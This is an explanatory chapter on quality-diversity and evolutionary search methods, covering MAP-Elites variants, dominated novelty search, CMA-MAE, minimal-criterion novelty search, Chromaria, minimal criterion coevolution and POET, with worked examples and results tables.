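A grid with n intervals for each of d numbers has nᵈ cells. The six-legged robot's grid was manageable because d was 6. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) considered a maze task where the descriptor was 25 positions along the robot's path, or 50 numbers. They calculated that even with two intervals per number, a table of pointers to the cells would take up 4,096 terabytes.

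Besides using memory, having far more cells than evaluations weakens selection, because almost every child lands in an empty cell and enters the archive without having to beat another agent. The archive fills with mediocre agents, and since parents are chosen from it at random, most children have mediocre parents.

CVT-MAP-Elites fixes the number of cells in advance, for example at 10,000, however many dimensions the descriptor has. Before the search begins, the method scatters a large number of random points over the descriptor space and places 10,000 centres among them. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres are well spread out. Each cell consists of all the descriptors closer to its centre than to any other (a Voronoi cell). The rest of the algorithm is the same as MAP-Elites.

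Vassiliades and colleagues compared the two on a simulated six-legged robot, using descriptors of 6 to 36 numbers. They built the archives with an intact robot, then removed each leg in turn and looked for the fastest gait in each archive. The speeds below are in metres per second, and those for damaged robots are averages over the six single-leg removals.

| Numbers in descriptor | Grid, intact | Voronoi, intact | Grid, damaged | Voronoi, damaged |
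|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 36 | too large to run | 0.44 | too large to run | 0.32 |

The grid for the 24-number descriptor had nearly 17 million cells. The longer descriptors were subsets of the gait's parameters, so the table shows that Voronoi cells work with long descriptors, but not that long descriptors are useful. The short descriptor, based on ground contact, did at least as well as the others.

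The grid's failure was less serious in a maze. It filled 72% of its cells when the descriptor had 2 numbers, 9% when it had 10 and 0.5% when it had 20, while CVT-MAP-Elites still filled 36% with 1,000 numbers. But a mostly empty grid with a million cells can still hold thousands of agents. When Vassiliades and colleagues blocked all but one of the routes to the goal, in 16 different ways, both methods nearly always had a robot in the archive that could reach the goal.

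The user still has to choose the number of cells. On the six-legged robot, 10 to 10,000 cells gave about the same top speed before damage, but 100,000 cells gave a clearly lower one. The centres also have to lie in parts of the descriptor space that agents can reach. If each position on a path is drawn at random from the whole maze, most of the paths require the robot to jump across the maze in one step, and their cells will stay empty. Vassiliades and colleagues therefore had to sample paths that stayed within the robot's top speed. They advise against the method when nobody knows the limits of the descriptor space beforehand, or when most combinations of descriptor values are impossible.

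### Archives without cells

An archive can also use its stored agents, rather than a grid, to define the places. In *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, Cully and Demiris (2017) store a new agent whenever its nearest neighbour in the archive is more than a distance l away. Otherwise, the two agents compete for one place. The archive therefore grows wherever the search finds new behaviour.

When a new agent competes with a neighbour for a place in the archive, choosing between them by quality alone causes a problem that Cully and Demiris call erosion. Suppose agents in the middle of the descriptor space tend to score higher than agents near the edge. Whenever a slightly better agent appears a little closer to the middle, it replaces its neighbour at the edge. Over many generations, the border moves inwards and the archive loses its most unusual agents. This happened in earlier work on walking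 robots, because slow gaits are easier to find than fast or sharply turning ones.

Their rule therefore considers the novelty score N as well as the quality Q. A new agent replaces its neighbour only if it is still further than l from every other stored agent and meets three conditions:

- its N is at least (1 − ε) times the neighbour's
- its Q is at least (1 − ε) times the neighbour's
- its percentage gain in one of the two is larger than its percentage loss in the other

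With ε = 0.1, a newcomer with quality 108 and novelty 1.9 replaces a stored agent with quality 100 and novelty 2.0, because its 8% gain in quality outweighs its 5% loss of novelty. A newcomer with quality 130 and novelty 1.7 does not replace the stored agent, because its 15% loss of novelty exceeds the 10% limit, which applies regardless of quality. In experiments, archives built with this rule looked much like those built with grids and showed no erosion.

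Cully and Demiris also compared ways of choosing parents. MAP-Elites gives every elite the same chance, so with 10,000 elites each one is the parent of only about one child in 10,000, and the search spends little time on any promising agent. Their alternative is a curiosity score. An agent starts at 0, gains 1 point when one of its children enters the archive and loses half a point when a child fails to. Agents with high scores become parents more often until their children stop getting in. On a six-legged robot learning to walk in every direction, choosing parents by curiosity score produced significantly better archives than giving them equal chances. On a simulated arm, the advantage was small when the archive used a distance threshold and negligible when it used a grid.

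The distance threshold l has to suit the whole descriptor space. If l is too large, the archive treats agents that differ in useful ways as duplicates, and if it is too small, the archive fills up with near-copies. The right value also varies between tasks. Some methods adjust l during the run to keep the archive at a set size, which makes them more complicated.

### Dominated novelty search

In *Dominated Novelty Search*, Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) drop both the cells and the threshold. They point out that most archives amount to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a modified score. In MAP-Elites, for example, the best agent in a cell keeps its quality as its score, every other agent in the cell gets minus infinity, and selection keeps the highest scores. Researchers can therefore replace the scoring rule and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

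Their own rule scores each agent by its distance from agents that are better than it:

> s(x) = (1/k) · [dist(b(x), b(y₁)) + … + dist(b(x), b(yₖ))]

Here y₁ to yₖ are the k agents nearest to x among those whose quality is higher than f(x). If fewer than k agents are better, the average covers all of them. If none is better, s(x) is infinite. In each generation the method adds the new children to the archive, scores every agent and keeps the N with the highest scores.

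The formula is the novelty score from the previous section, computed only against better agents. An agent can raise its score by behaving less like those agents, or by improving until its close neighbours are no longer better than it.

For example, take k = 1, a descriptor of one number, and three agents competing for two places:

| Agent | Quality | Descriptor | Nearest better agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
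| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | none | infinite |
| B | 0.8 | 0.15 | A | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.90 | B | 0.75 |

The archive keeps agents A and C but discards B, even though B performs much better than C. B behaves almost the same way as A and performs slightly worse, while no agent that performs better than C behaves like it.

C can lose its place. If an agent D arrives with quality 0.55 and descriptor 0.88, C's nearest better agent is then only 0.02 away, and D takes C's place with a score of at least 0.73. The size of the region in which agents compete adjusts automatically, so D would also have displaced C if they had been ten times further apart.

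Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared this with MAP-Elites, a distance-threshold archive and a method that moves its cells during the search, running each ten times per task. To score every method the same way, they projected each final population onto a separate grid with randomly placed centres, then measured how much of the grid was filled and how good its elites were.

Dominated novelty search beat MAP-Elites on a two-legged walker, where some combinations of foot contact are impossible, and on a four-legged robot in an area with obstacles, where the robot couldn't reach some positions. They performed about equally on the same four-legged robot in an open area. This pattern would be expected if the advantage comes from not reserving places for impossible behaviour. Dominated novelty search beat the other two methods on all three tasks.

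They then used a maze in which the descriptor was a series of up to 30 positions along the path. Dominated novelty search beat MAP-Elites at every length. It beat the other two methods significantly at most lengths, but not with 2 or 10 positions. It also performed best with a descriptor learned by a neural network. The range of such a descriptor isn't known in advance, so a fixed grid can't be used.

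The user still has to choose the descriptor, the archive size and k, and the distance measure now matters more. If one number in the descriptor ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second will determine the result of almost every comparison unless the user rescales it.

### Which admitted agents last

In MAP-Elites, an elite loses its place only when a better agent lands in its cell. Under dominated novelty search, every agent must compete again for its place in each generation, and a newcomer can push out an agent with quite different behaviour by raising the number of high scores. An agent that enters the archive may therefore not stay there. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) investigated whether parents that are good at producing offspring that enter the archive are also good at producing offspring that stay.

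The experiments used three simulated tasks: an arm with 128 joints, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker. Each run lasted 10,000 generations of 256 children, with archives of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 agents. For each child, the researchers recorded properties of its parent, such as its quality and its lineage depth, meaning the number of reproduction steps back to a random ancestor. They also checked whether the child entered the archive and whether it was still there 1,000 generations later.

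Several properties correlated in opposite directions with entering the archive and lasting in it, most clearly lineage depth. On all three tasks, with archives of 1,024 agents, children that got in tended to have parents with short lineages, but children that lasted tended to have parents with long ones. The link between depth and survival was also stronger in larger archives, where a smaller share of the agents changes in each generation.

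Choosing parents whose children are likely to last didn't help. On the four-legged robot, a moderate preference for high-quality parents did no better than choosing all parents with equal probability. A strong preference cut the QD-score, the summed quality of all elites, by 44% with 1,024 agents and by 64% with 4,096. The best agent was about as good as before, but the archive lost much of its variety. Favouring long or short lineages made no measurable difference.

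This seems to conflict with Cully and Demiris, whose curiosity score did improve the search. But that score depends on how an agent's earlier children fared, whereas Calamita and colleagues wanted a signal available before an agent has any. The archives also worked by different rules. The new study does show that a property can predict which offspring survive without being a good basis for choosing parents. If the search always favours the same kind of parent, the children become more alike, and an archive that rewards difference keeps fewer of them.

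### Better ways to make candidates

The archive's rule for keeping agents matters only if the search produces good candidates. Random mutation works for a gait with 36 parameters, but a neural network controller may have thousands of weights, and changing them at random rarely improves the controller. Three families of methods produce more promising candidates.

The method of producing new agents that takes the least compute uses two elites as parents. It copies one, adds a little random noise, and moves the copy some distance along the straight line between the two. If good agents have weights in common, moving along that line tends to preserve those weights. Calamita and colleagues produced all their new agents this way.

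Gradient-based variants, such as PGA-MAP-Elites, borrow from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They record what each agent observes, what it does and what reward follows, and use these records to train a second network, the critic, to predict how much future reward an action will bring. They then take an elite from the archive and adjust its weights in the direction that the critic predicts will raise the reward. They usually make half of the children this way and the rest by ordinary variation, because the gradient steps improve quality but are not designed to find new behaviour.

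Covariance-adapting variants, such as CMA-ME, draw children from a Gaussian distribution over the weights. After each batch, the method ranks the children by how much they improved the archive, then shifts the distribution towards the best of them and stretches it in directions that have led to improvements, including directions in which several weights change together. Recording how every weight varies with every other takes about 50 million numbers for a network with 10,000 weights, so large networks need approximations. One option is to estimate the gradients of the quality and of each number in the descriptor, and adapt only how strongly to follow each one. With a two-number descriptor, that leaves three values to adapt.

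CMA-ME has a weakness: it moves away from a good region too soon. Once a cell has a strong elite, another equally strong child counts for nothing, while a poor child in an empty cell counts as a discovery. Fontaine and Nikolaidis addressed this in CMA-MAE by giving each cell an acceptance threshold t that rises gradually. A child enters if f(x) > t, and the threshold then moves part of the way towards the child's quality:

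> t ← (1 − α) · t + α · f(x)

The method ranks children by f(x) − t, their quality minus the cell's threshold. Suppose t starts at 0, α is 0.1, and three children with quality 100 land in the same cell in turn. They score 100, 90 and 81, because the threshold rises from 0 to 10 and then to 19. Scores in the cell fall slowly, so the search stays there for a while before moving on. With α = 1, the threshold jumps straight to 100 and the second child scores 0, much as in CMA-ME. The threshold never moves if α = 0, and the method becomes an ordinary search for quality.

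A low threshold can also let in a child that is worse than the cell's best agent so far. The method therefore keeps the best agents in a second archive, which it returns to the user.

### The stepping-stone argument

An archive of thousands of agents is clearly useful to someone who wants variety. The stepping-stone argument says that it also helps someone who wants only one very good agent:

1. On hard problems, the path from a random agent to a very good one often passes through agents that score poorly.
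2. Nobody can tell beforehand which poor agents are on the path.
3. An archive that keeps the best agent of every kind will keep some of them, because they compete only with agents that behave like them.
4. Changing a good agent of one kind sometimes produces a good agent of another kind.
5. So a search for good agents of every kind can find a better single agent than a search that only pursues the highest score.

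The fourth premise is the most directly testable by experiment. Cully and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random sampling on their simulated six-legged robot, giving each 20 million evaluations. MAP-Elites filled 83% of the cells and random sampling filled 55%. The average speed was 0.22 metres per second for MAP-Elites and 0.06 for random sampling, so changing existing elites works far better than starting from scratch. Cully and Demiris also report that one joint search for walking in every direction was at least five times faster than optimising each direction separately. Neither comparison shows that breadth helps to find the fastest gait. Testing that would require comparing a broad search with a well-tuned search for speed alone.

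The main objection to keeping many kinds of agent is that it can slow the search for the best one. If a problem isn't deceptive, a direct search will find the best agent while a quality-diversity search is still improving weaker kinds. Even on a deceptive problem, only a few elites may lead to better agents, and if all elites are equally likely to be selected, the search spends most of its effort on the others. Mouret and Clune's soft-robot results fit this objection, since MAP-Elites found no significantly better robot than the other methods did, though it did find a better network on the retina problem. Keeping more agents isn't always better either. Cully and Demiris describe an experiment in which Lehman and colleagues deleted all but 10 agents from a MAP-Elites archive every 100,000 generations. In some settings this raised the number of filled cells by 20% and the average quality by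 50%.

The third premise also depends on the descriptor, as the direction descriptor's poor results in Pugh and colleagues' mazes showed. But when Cully and colleagues drew six descriptor numbers at random from 63 candidates, their damaged robot recovered almost as well, at 0.23 metres per second compared with 0.24. All 63 described how the robot walked, such as the tilt of its body or the force on each leg. A poor choice among relevant descriptors therefore does less harm than a descriptor unrelated to the task.

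There is also a mathematical result in favour of the argument. Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, analysed the problem of choosing k items out of n to maximise a value that never falls when an item is added. An example is placing k sensors so that they cover as much ground as possible. In the simplest case the value is submodular, which means that an item adds less the more items there already are. Finding the best choice is intractable in general, but MAP-Elites finds one worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, in an expected time of order

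> n² · (log n + k).

The descriptor is the number of items chosen from the n available, so the archive has n + 1 cells and keeps the best set of each size. The proof bounds the time needed to add each item. Suppose the archive holds a good set of three items. Adding some fourth item would close a fair part of the remaining gap to the best value. The search picks that set as the parent with probability 1/(n + 1), and a mutation adds exactly that item with probability at least 1/(e·n), so the step takes at most e·n·(n + 1) attempts on average. For n = 100, that is about 27,000 attempts per item. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps only the highest-valued sets needs exponential time on some problems of this kind, because it can discard small sets that lead to good large ones.

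The proof confirms that an archive can make an otherwise hopeless search feasible, but the conditions are close to ideal. The descriptor counts progress towards a full set, and from every cell a single small change leads to a good agent in the next. A designer who knew this much about a problem could also use the standard greedy method, which adds the most valuable item at each step. It has the same 63% guarantee and needs only about 1,000 evaluations for n = 100 and k = 10. Nobody has proved that such a chain of cells exists for a walking robot.

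## The minimal criterion: a pass mark for admission

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail test applied to each candidate on its own, unlike the archive rules described so far, which compare a new agent with agents already stored. Only candidates that pass may enter the archive or become parents, and passing by a wide margin gives no further advantage.

Suppose g(x) is the number of seconds that a walking robot stays upright, and the pass mark τ is 5. The criterion is then

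> m(x) = 1 if g(x) ≥ τ, and m(x) = 0 otherwise.

A robot that falls after 4.9 seconds fails. Robots that stay up for 5.1 and 15 seconds both pass, and the criterion does not rank one above the other. Fitness search would rank the robots by g(x) itself and favour the one that lasted 15 seconds.

Several other selection rules look similar:

| Rule | Example | Does the result depend on other agents? | Does a wider margin help? |
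|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | stays upright for 5 seconds | usually not | no |
| Quality score | the best walkers have the most offspring | yes | yes |
| Constraint on the design | costs less than a set amount | no | no |
| Novelty threshold | lies further than l from every stored agent | yes | no |
| Contest for a cell | beats the cell's current elite | yes | yes, against later challengers |

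Any number of candidates can pass a minimal criterion, from none to the whole population. Letting the best 20% reproduce also sorts candidates into two groups, but it makes them compete on quality, because exactly 20% get through however good or bad they are.

A design constraint is harder to distinguish from a minimal criterion, because both are pass-or-fail tests. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Constrained Novelty Search*, give the example of a machine part with a maximum cost. The constraint describes an acceptable final product, whereas a minimal criterion determines which candidates may reproduce during the search. A search can still breed from parts that break the constraint, and can lower their scores, repair them or evolve them separately. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, add that a meaningful criterion should involve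 interacting with the world in some way, which a cost limit does not.

One system can combine several of these rules. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), a language model evolves programs that shorten texts. Each program goes through three tests, each with more samples and a higher threshold than the last. Programs that pass all three get a quality score from a fresh evaluation on the full training set. A MAP-Elites archive also sorts programs into 48 cells by code complexity and how much they shorten the text.

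### Borderline cases

A verifier that accepts only correct answers can be a minimal criterion if the search continues after an answer passes. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), programs that crash or run out of time never become parents. On one programming problem, a program must produce an acceptable result on all 150 test cases to enter the archive. Valid programs still differ in their scores, and the search keeps looking for better ones, so validity is a minimal criterion and the score measures quality. If the user wants any one correct answer, passing the verifier is the objective, and the search ends when a candidate passes.

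A threshold that rises during the run combines pass-or-fail selection with selection relative to the rest of the population. Maesani, Fernando and Floreano (2014), in *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*, set limits on several properties of a candidate, such as three electrical characteristics of a filter circuit. The limits at first include the whole random population. The method then tightens them until they exclude at least a set fraction of the candidates, lets the survivors multiply, and tightens them again. Between changes, selection is pass-or-fail, because a candidate well inside the limits produces no more offspring than one just inside them. But the candidate well inside is more likely to survive the next change, and the new limits depend on the rest of the population.

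The pass mark can also be a share of the best score so far, which makes admission a lenient form of competition. In *Organon* (2026), an AI agent rewrites the rules of its own evolutionary search, and on one task it kept extra candidates only if they reached 55% of the best score. If the best score is 200, the mark is 110 and a candidate with 120 qualifies. If another candidate then reaches 300, the mark rises to 165 and the first candidate no longer qualifies.

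A criterion can also be so strict that it amounts to the objective. If only robots that reach the exit of a maze may reproduce, the criterion does not help the search find a first solution, because no robot qualifies until one has solved the maze. It could still be useful afterwards to someone who wants many different routes to the exit.

### Minimal criteria novelty search

Lehman and Stanley introduced the minimal criterion as an addition to novelty search in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). Their method, minimal criteria novelty search, works roughly like this:

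1. Choose a descriptor and a criterion, and create a starting population.
2. Run each candidate, record its descriptor and check whether it passes.
3. Give candidates that pass their ordinary novelty score, and give the rest a score of zero.
4. Choose parents by score and make children from them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a candidate solves the task or the budget runs out.

The criterion suits the maze without outer walls, where plain novelty search had nearly always failed because robots kept finding new places to stop outside. If the criterion is to stay within the maze, a robot that leaves scores zero, however unusual its final position. Robots that stay inside are still scored on how different they are from one another, and they get no credit for being close to the exit.

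In two maze experiments, minimal criteria novelty search found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness search. But mazes are a favourable case, because the designer knows that everything outside the walls is useless.

If every candidate fails, every score is zero, so the method has no basis for choosing parents and searches at random until a candidate passes. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest starting a difficult run with a seed, a candidate already known to pass.

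Liapis and colleagues measured how serious this problem is without a seed. They evolved maps for a strategy game, and a map passed if paths connected each player's base to every other base and every resource. They ran each method 50 times, with 100 maps per generation for 100 generations. The table shows how many runs found at least one passing map when the methods made new maps mostly by crossover.

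| Map size | Passing maps per million random ones | Minimal criteria novelty search | Plain novelty search | Separate population for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 30,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 × 12 | 852 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| 16 × 16 | 10 | 7 | 34 | 50 |

Plain novelty search found passing maps more often on the large grid but rarely kept them, because its score does not reward passing. The method in the last column keeps maps that fail in a separate population and selects those with the fewest missing paths. Any child that passes moves to the main population, where the method selects for novelty.

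Discarding every failing map also reduced variety. On medium maps, two passing maps from minimal criteria novelty search differed on average in 30% of their squares, compared with 42% for the method with a separate population. Liapis and colleagues think this is because failing maps contain useful material, and some of their descendants would have passed. But the results depended heavily on the variation operator. With mutation alone, minimal criteria novelty search found passing maps in all 50 runs at every size, and its large maps were about as varied as those of the other method.

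### Chromaria

In their 2010 paper, Lehman and Stanley also proposed viewing natural evolution as a process that keeps finding new ways to do the same thing, which is to survive and reproduce. Soros and Stanley built an artificial world, Chromaria, to study whether a minimal criterion could support open-ended evolution, by which they mean evolution that goes on producing new forms.

Chromaria is a flat world with a coloured border and a white interior. Its creatures are coloured shapes, each controlled by a neural network. The network receives the creature's compass heading and the colours of the ground under and just ahead of it. It steers the creature and determines when the creature plants itself. Each creature has one attempt, and passes if it has moved away from its birthplace and its colours are similar enough to those of the ground where it stops.

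To compare colours, the program sorts every pixel into one of eight colours and calculates the share of each colour in the body and in the patch of ground. It adds up the absolute differences between the shares, and the creature passes if the total is below 1, which means that more than half of the colouring matches. For example, a creature that is half blue and half magenta passes on ground that is 40% blue, 50% magenta and 10% white, because the total is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. On white ground the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, so it fails.

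A creature that fails disappears without offspring, while one that passes stays where it is for the rest of the run and joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which take turns to reproduce. A creature with a close colour match gets no more turns than one with a poor match. The planted bodies also change the ground, so a creature whose colours matched nothing at the start may later be able to plant on another creature.

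Soros and Stanley propose four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution:

- Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees made it possible for giraffes to evolve.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- There must be no built-in limit on how large and complex individuals can become.

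The first condition implies that evolution must begin with an individual that already passes. For Chromaria, Soros and Stanley bred the starting bodies by hand and used novelty search to find a network that could plant each one. They deliberately leave quality out of the list because, in their view, nobody knows which discoveries will lead to others, so any ranking may block a useful path.

Soros and Stanley tested the condition about new opportunities by comparing normal runs with control runs in which creatures could not sense one another, so only the original border and background counted. They ran five normal and five control runs in each of two worlds with different border colours, for 50,000 reproductions. They recorded each creature's position at ten moments and calculated the variance of these positions within each run. The variance averaged 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in control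 runs in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the other. The population spread and developed new colours in every normal run but in none of the controls.

The result supports that condition in one artificial world, but both versions had a minimal criterion, so it doesn't show that evolution needs one. Taylor's *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) gives a different list, which includes individuals that reproduce robustly and can have more complex offspring. Robust reproduction means surviving long enough to reproduce at least once, which is close to the minimal criterion that Soros and Stanley see on Earth. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that researchers keep having to refine such requirements because of later evidence.

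### How strict should the criterion be?

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied how closely Chromaria's creatures had to match a colour to reproduce. They made 20 runs with the original threshold, which they express as 87.5%, and ten each with a strict threshold of 95%, a forgiving one of 75%, and no criterion. Without a criterion, every creature had offspring whatever it did. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days.

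To measure variety, they divided the possible body colours into 216 bins and counted how many the parents had occupied by the end of the run. They also counted the colour groups in the parent queue every 250 reproductions, treating neighbouring occupied bins as part of the same group. For example, a queue of bluish and yellow creatures might form two groups.

| Criterion | Bins filled over the run | Average number of colour groups | Share of creatures that planted successfully |
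|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (95%) | 51 | 1.3 | rose |
| Moderate (87.5%) | 178.5 | 2.2 | rose |
| Forgiving (75%) | 216 | 8.6 | rose |
| None | 216 | 12.2 | fell to zero |

Under the strict criterion, the world stayed mostly magenta, blue and white and hardly changed. Under the moderate criterion, the population moved through most of the colour range while staying in a few groups at any time, which Soros and colleagues regard as orderly change. The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviour but looked more chaotic.

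In all ten runs without a criterion, the population filled every colour bin and then stagnated. Creatures gradually lost the ability to plant, even though any attempt would have succeeded, and many crashed into walls. With a criterion, the share of successful planters roughly doubled over time, so a strict criterion does not necessarily mean that few candidates pass.

The forgiving setting, 75%, may have placed almost no limit on colour. If the percentages use the same scale as the 2014 formula, 95% allows a total colour difference of 0.4, 87.5% allows 1, and 75% allows 2, which is the largest difference possible and occurs only when a body and a patch of ground have no colour in common. In that case, the 75% setting mainly tested whether a creature could move away from its birthplace and then plant itself. Even that test kept the population from losing the ability to plant.

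Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. But their runs without a criterion had no other form of selection either, so the experiment shows only that planting declines when there is no selection at all. Mutations that damage planting accumulate if they never prevent a creature from reproducing. A quality score or a reward for novelty might also have prevented the decline, but the study didn't test either.

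*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (Kachler and Miras, 2023) approached the same hypothesis with a simulation in which a predator reproduced when it caught a prey robot. When a predator died, the nearest prey reproduced if it was close enough, even if it was close only because it was bad at escaping. Over ten runs, predators became better than random ones at approaching prey, while prey hardly improved at escaping. Kachler and Miras think the clearer criterion for predators is a likely reason, but they note that prey also did not die of age, which may have weakened selection. Selection among predators was also partly competitive, since the predator that had gone longest without a catch was usually the next to die.

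### The argument for pass-or-fail selection

The argument for using only a pass mark comes from biology. Bacteria, trees and giraffes all survive and reproduce, and none had to get closer than the others to a common goal. If natural evolution produced such variety with a pass mark alone, an artificial search might do the same. However, organisms also compete for food, space and mates. Maesani and colleagues point out that Darwin described both competition for scarce resources and the elimination of individuals that cannot cope with their surroundings. Soros and Stanley reply that competition in nature is a by-product of the requirement to reproduce, so a designer need not build it in separately. This makes it reasonable to try a pass mark, but we cannot tell from the history of life how well one works without competition.

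The next premise is that competition for a single score removes variety, because the descendants of the best candidates take over. Maesani and colleagues tested this by comparing their method of tightening limits with a standard genetic algorithm on ten mathematical problems, 50 times each. Their method kept more genetic diversity on all ten and ended with more distinct solutions on nine, though it needed more evaluations per run. Part of the gain came from a separate rule that gave small families of related candidates a better chance to reproduce. Without that rule, their method beat the standard algorithm on only four problems and roughly matched it on the others. MAP-Elites also preserves variety while making agents compete, so the premise holds only for competition across the whole population.

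Supporters conclude from these premises that a pass mark leaves more routes open to the search. A mutation with no immediate benefit survives as long as its carrier still passes, and it may turn out to be a stepping stone.

A lax criterion may let the population drift. Lehman and Stanley address this by rewarding novelty among the candidates that pass, which gives the search a direction. Chromaria has no such reward and relies on the criterion being difficult enough. The 2016 experiment suggests that a fairly weak requirement can prevent complete collapse, but it doesn't show how to calculate how strict the requirement should be for another problem.

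With a strict criterion, the search may never start. One remedy is to seed the search with a candidate that already passes, if someone can find one. Another is to start with wide limits and tighten them gradually, which requires no seed. Neither helps when the useful stepping stones are themselves failures. On one task in *Organon*, the agent deliberately kept the two most recent failed candidates, which a pure minimal criterion would have discarded, so that later steps could repair them.

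The remaining objection is that the criterion still reflects the designer's aim, because someone has to choose it. In the open maze, it reflects the knowledge that the exit lies inside. Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs, argued in 1991 that selection rules set by the programmer can never be as creative as natural selection. He wanted organisms to build their own offspring, so that they could in effect create their own standards of fitness. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) argues that self-reproduction is not enough, because the world must also allow new kinds of interaction to evolve.

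Soros and Stanley accept that the designer chooses the pass mark but want the ways of meeting it to be open. In Chromaria, the colour-matching rule never changes, but each new planter changes the ground. This works only if the agents can alter what it takes to pass. Agents in an ordinary maze cannot, so the criterion remains the designer's hint about where to search. Researchers can instead let two populations set each other's criteria. Dai and colleagues apply pass-or-fail filters to both language models and their tasks.

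## Minimal criteria when agents and tasks evolve together

In coevolution, two populations, such as agents and tasks, change together, and each serves as the test for the other. A minimal criterion can therefore change during a search without anyone adjusting it. For example, if an agent must solve at least one maze to pass, and the mazes are evolving too, the test for new agents changes as the mazes do.

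Most coevolution rewards agents for beating opponents or for working well in a team. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) instead set a minimal criterion that both agents and tasks had to meet.

### Mazes and maze solvers

The agents in their experiment are neural networks that steer through mazes. Let s(a, m) be 1 if agent a reaches the exit of maze m, and 0 otherwise. The two criteria are then:

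Agent a passes if s(a, m) = 1 for at least one maze m in the population, and maze m passes if s(a, m) = 1 for at least one agent a in the population.

The search works roughly like this:

1. Find a few agents and mazes that already meet the criteria, and put them in two queues.
2. Take some parents from the front of each queue, make mutated children from them, and send the parents to the back.
3. Test the new agents on the mazes and the new mazes on the agents.
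4. Add every child that passes to the end of its queue and discard the rest.
5. If a queue is too long, remove its oldest members. Go back to step 2.

Parents take turns, as in Chromaria, so an agent that solves ten mazes has no more children than an agent that solves one. Soros and colleagues set the criterion's strictness by hand in Chromaria, but here it depends on which mazes are in the queue. Suppose the queue holds three mazes and agent X solves only the oldest and simplest. X's children can pass by solving that maze too. Once it leaves the queue, a new agent has to solve one of the other two, so a child no better than X fails.

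The method uses neither a behaviour descriptor nor a novelty archive. Brant and Stanley left them out because, in nature, nothing measures novelty and organisms only have to survive long enough to reproduce. In the maze world, each new maze gives agents another way to meet the minimal criterion, and each new agent may be able to solve a new kind of maze. Nobody has to decide in advance which differences between agents matter, so the method avoids the problems of a badly chosen descriptor.

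A single run produced a wide variety of maze layouts and successful paths through them, and the mazes became more complex over time. Later versions let the mazes grow without a fixed limit, and another version evolved robot bodies together with their controllers.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the method has two weaknesses. Once an agent has solved a maze, nothing pushes it or its descendants to solve that maze better. The search also deletes any new maze that no current agent can solve, even if one could have learned to solve it with a little practice, so difficulty can rise only by drift.

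### Limiting how many agents a maze can support

Under the original criterion, any number of agents can qualify by solving the same easy maze. A thousand near-copies of one solver can therefore fill places that more unusual agents could have used.

In *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation* (2020), Brant and Stanley limited how many agents can meet the minimal criterion by solving the same maze. If the limit is five and five agents have already passed by solving an easy maze, a sixth has to solve a different maze that is still below its limit. The first agent to solve a difficult maze therefore has an advantage over another agent that solves the easy one, even though neither is scored for novelty.

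With the limit in place, the population stayed diverse without any comparison of genetic distance, a more common way to protect variety. The limit brings back some competition, since whether an agent passes depends on how many others have already used the same maze. This is still milder than competition for a single score, because an agent doesn't have to outperform the five that used a maze first and can pass by solving another maze that is still available.

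### POET: terrains and walkers in pairs

POET, which Wang and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, adds training to coevolution. Its tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker much like the one in the textbook example. POET pairs each course, or terrain, with its own agent and trains the agent on it. A terrain counts as solved when the agent reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

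A run starts with flat ground and an agent with random weights. It then repeats the following steps, some of them only at intervals:

1. **Make new terrains.** A terrain may reproduce if its agent scores at least 200 on it. The system changes some of its settings at random, such as the height of stumps, the width of gaps or the roughness of the ground. It makes up to 512 such children, and each starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
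2. **Apply the minimal criterion.** Only terrains on which the copied agent scores between 50 and 300 remain.
3. **Rank by novelty.** A terrain's novelty is its average distance from the five most similar terrains, past or present. (One passage of the paper gives priority to the terrains with the lowest scores instead.)
4. **Admit the top candidates.** The system first tries the other agents on each candidate terrain and checks the score limits again, because one of those agents may find the terrain too easy. If there are then too many terrains, the oldest leave.
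5. **Train.** Each agent takes one training step on its own terrain.
6. **Transfer.** The system tries each agent on the other terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The two score limits replace the requirement that an agent can already solve the task:

| Score of the copied agent on a new terrain | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 20 | too hard |
| 120 | passes, although the agent can't solve it yet |
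| 250 | passes, because there is still room to improve |
| 320 | too easy |

The second row shows the main difference from the maze method, which would have deleted that terrain. POET keeps it because the agent has made some progress there and will now get training.

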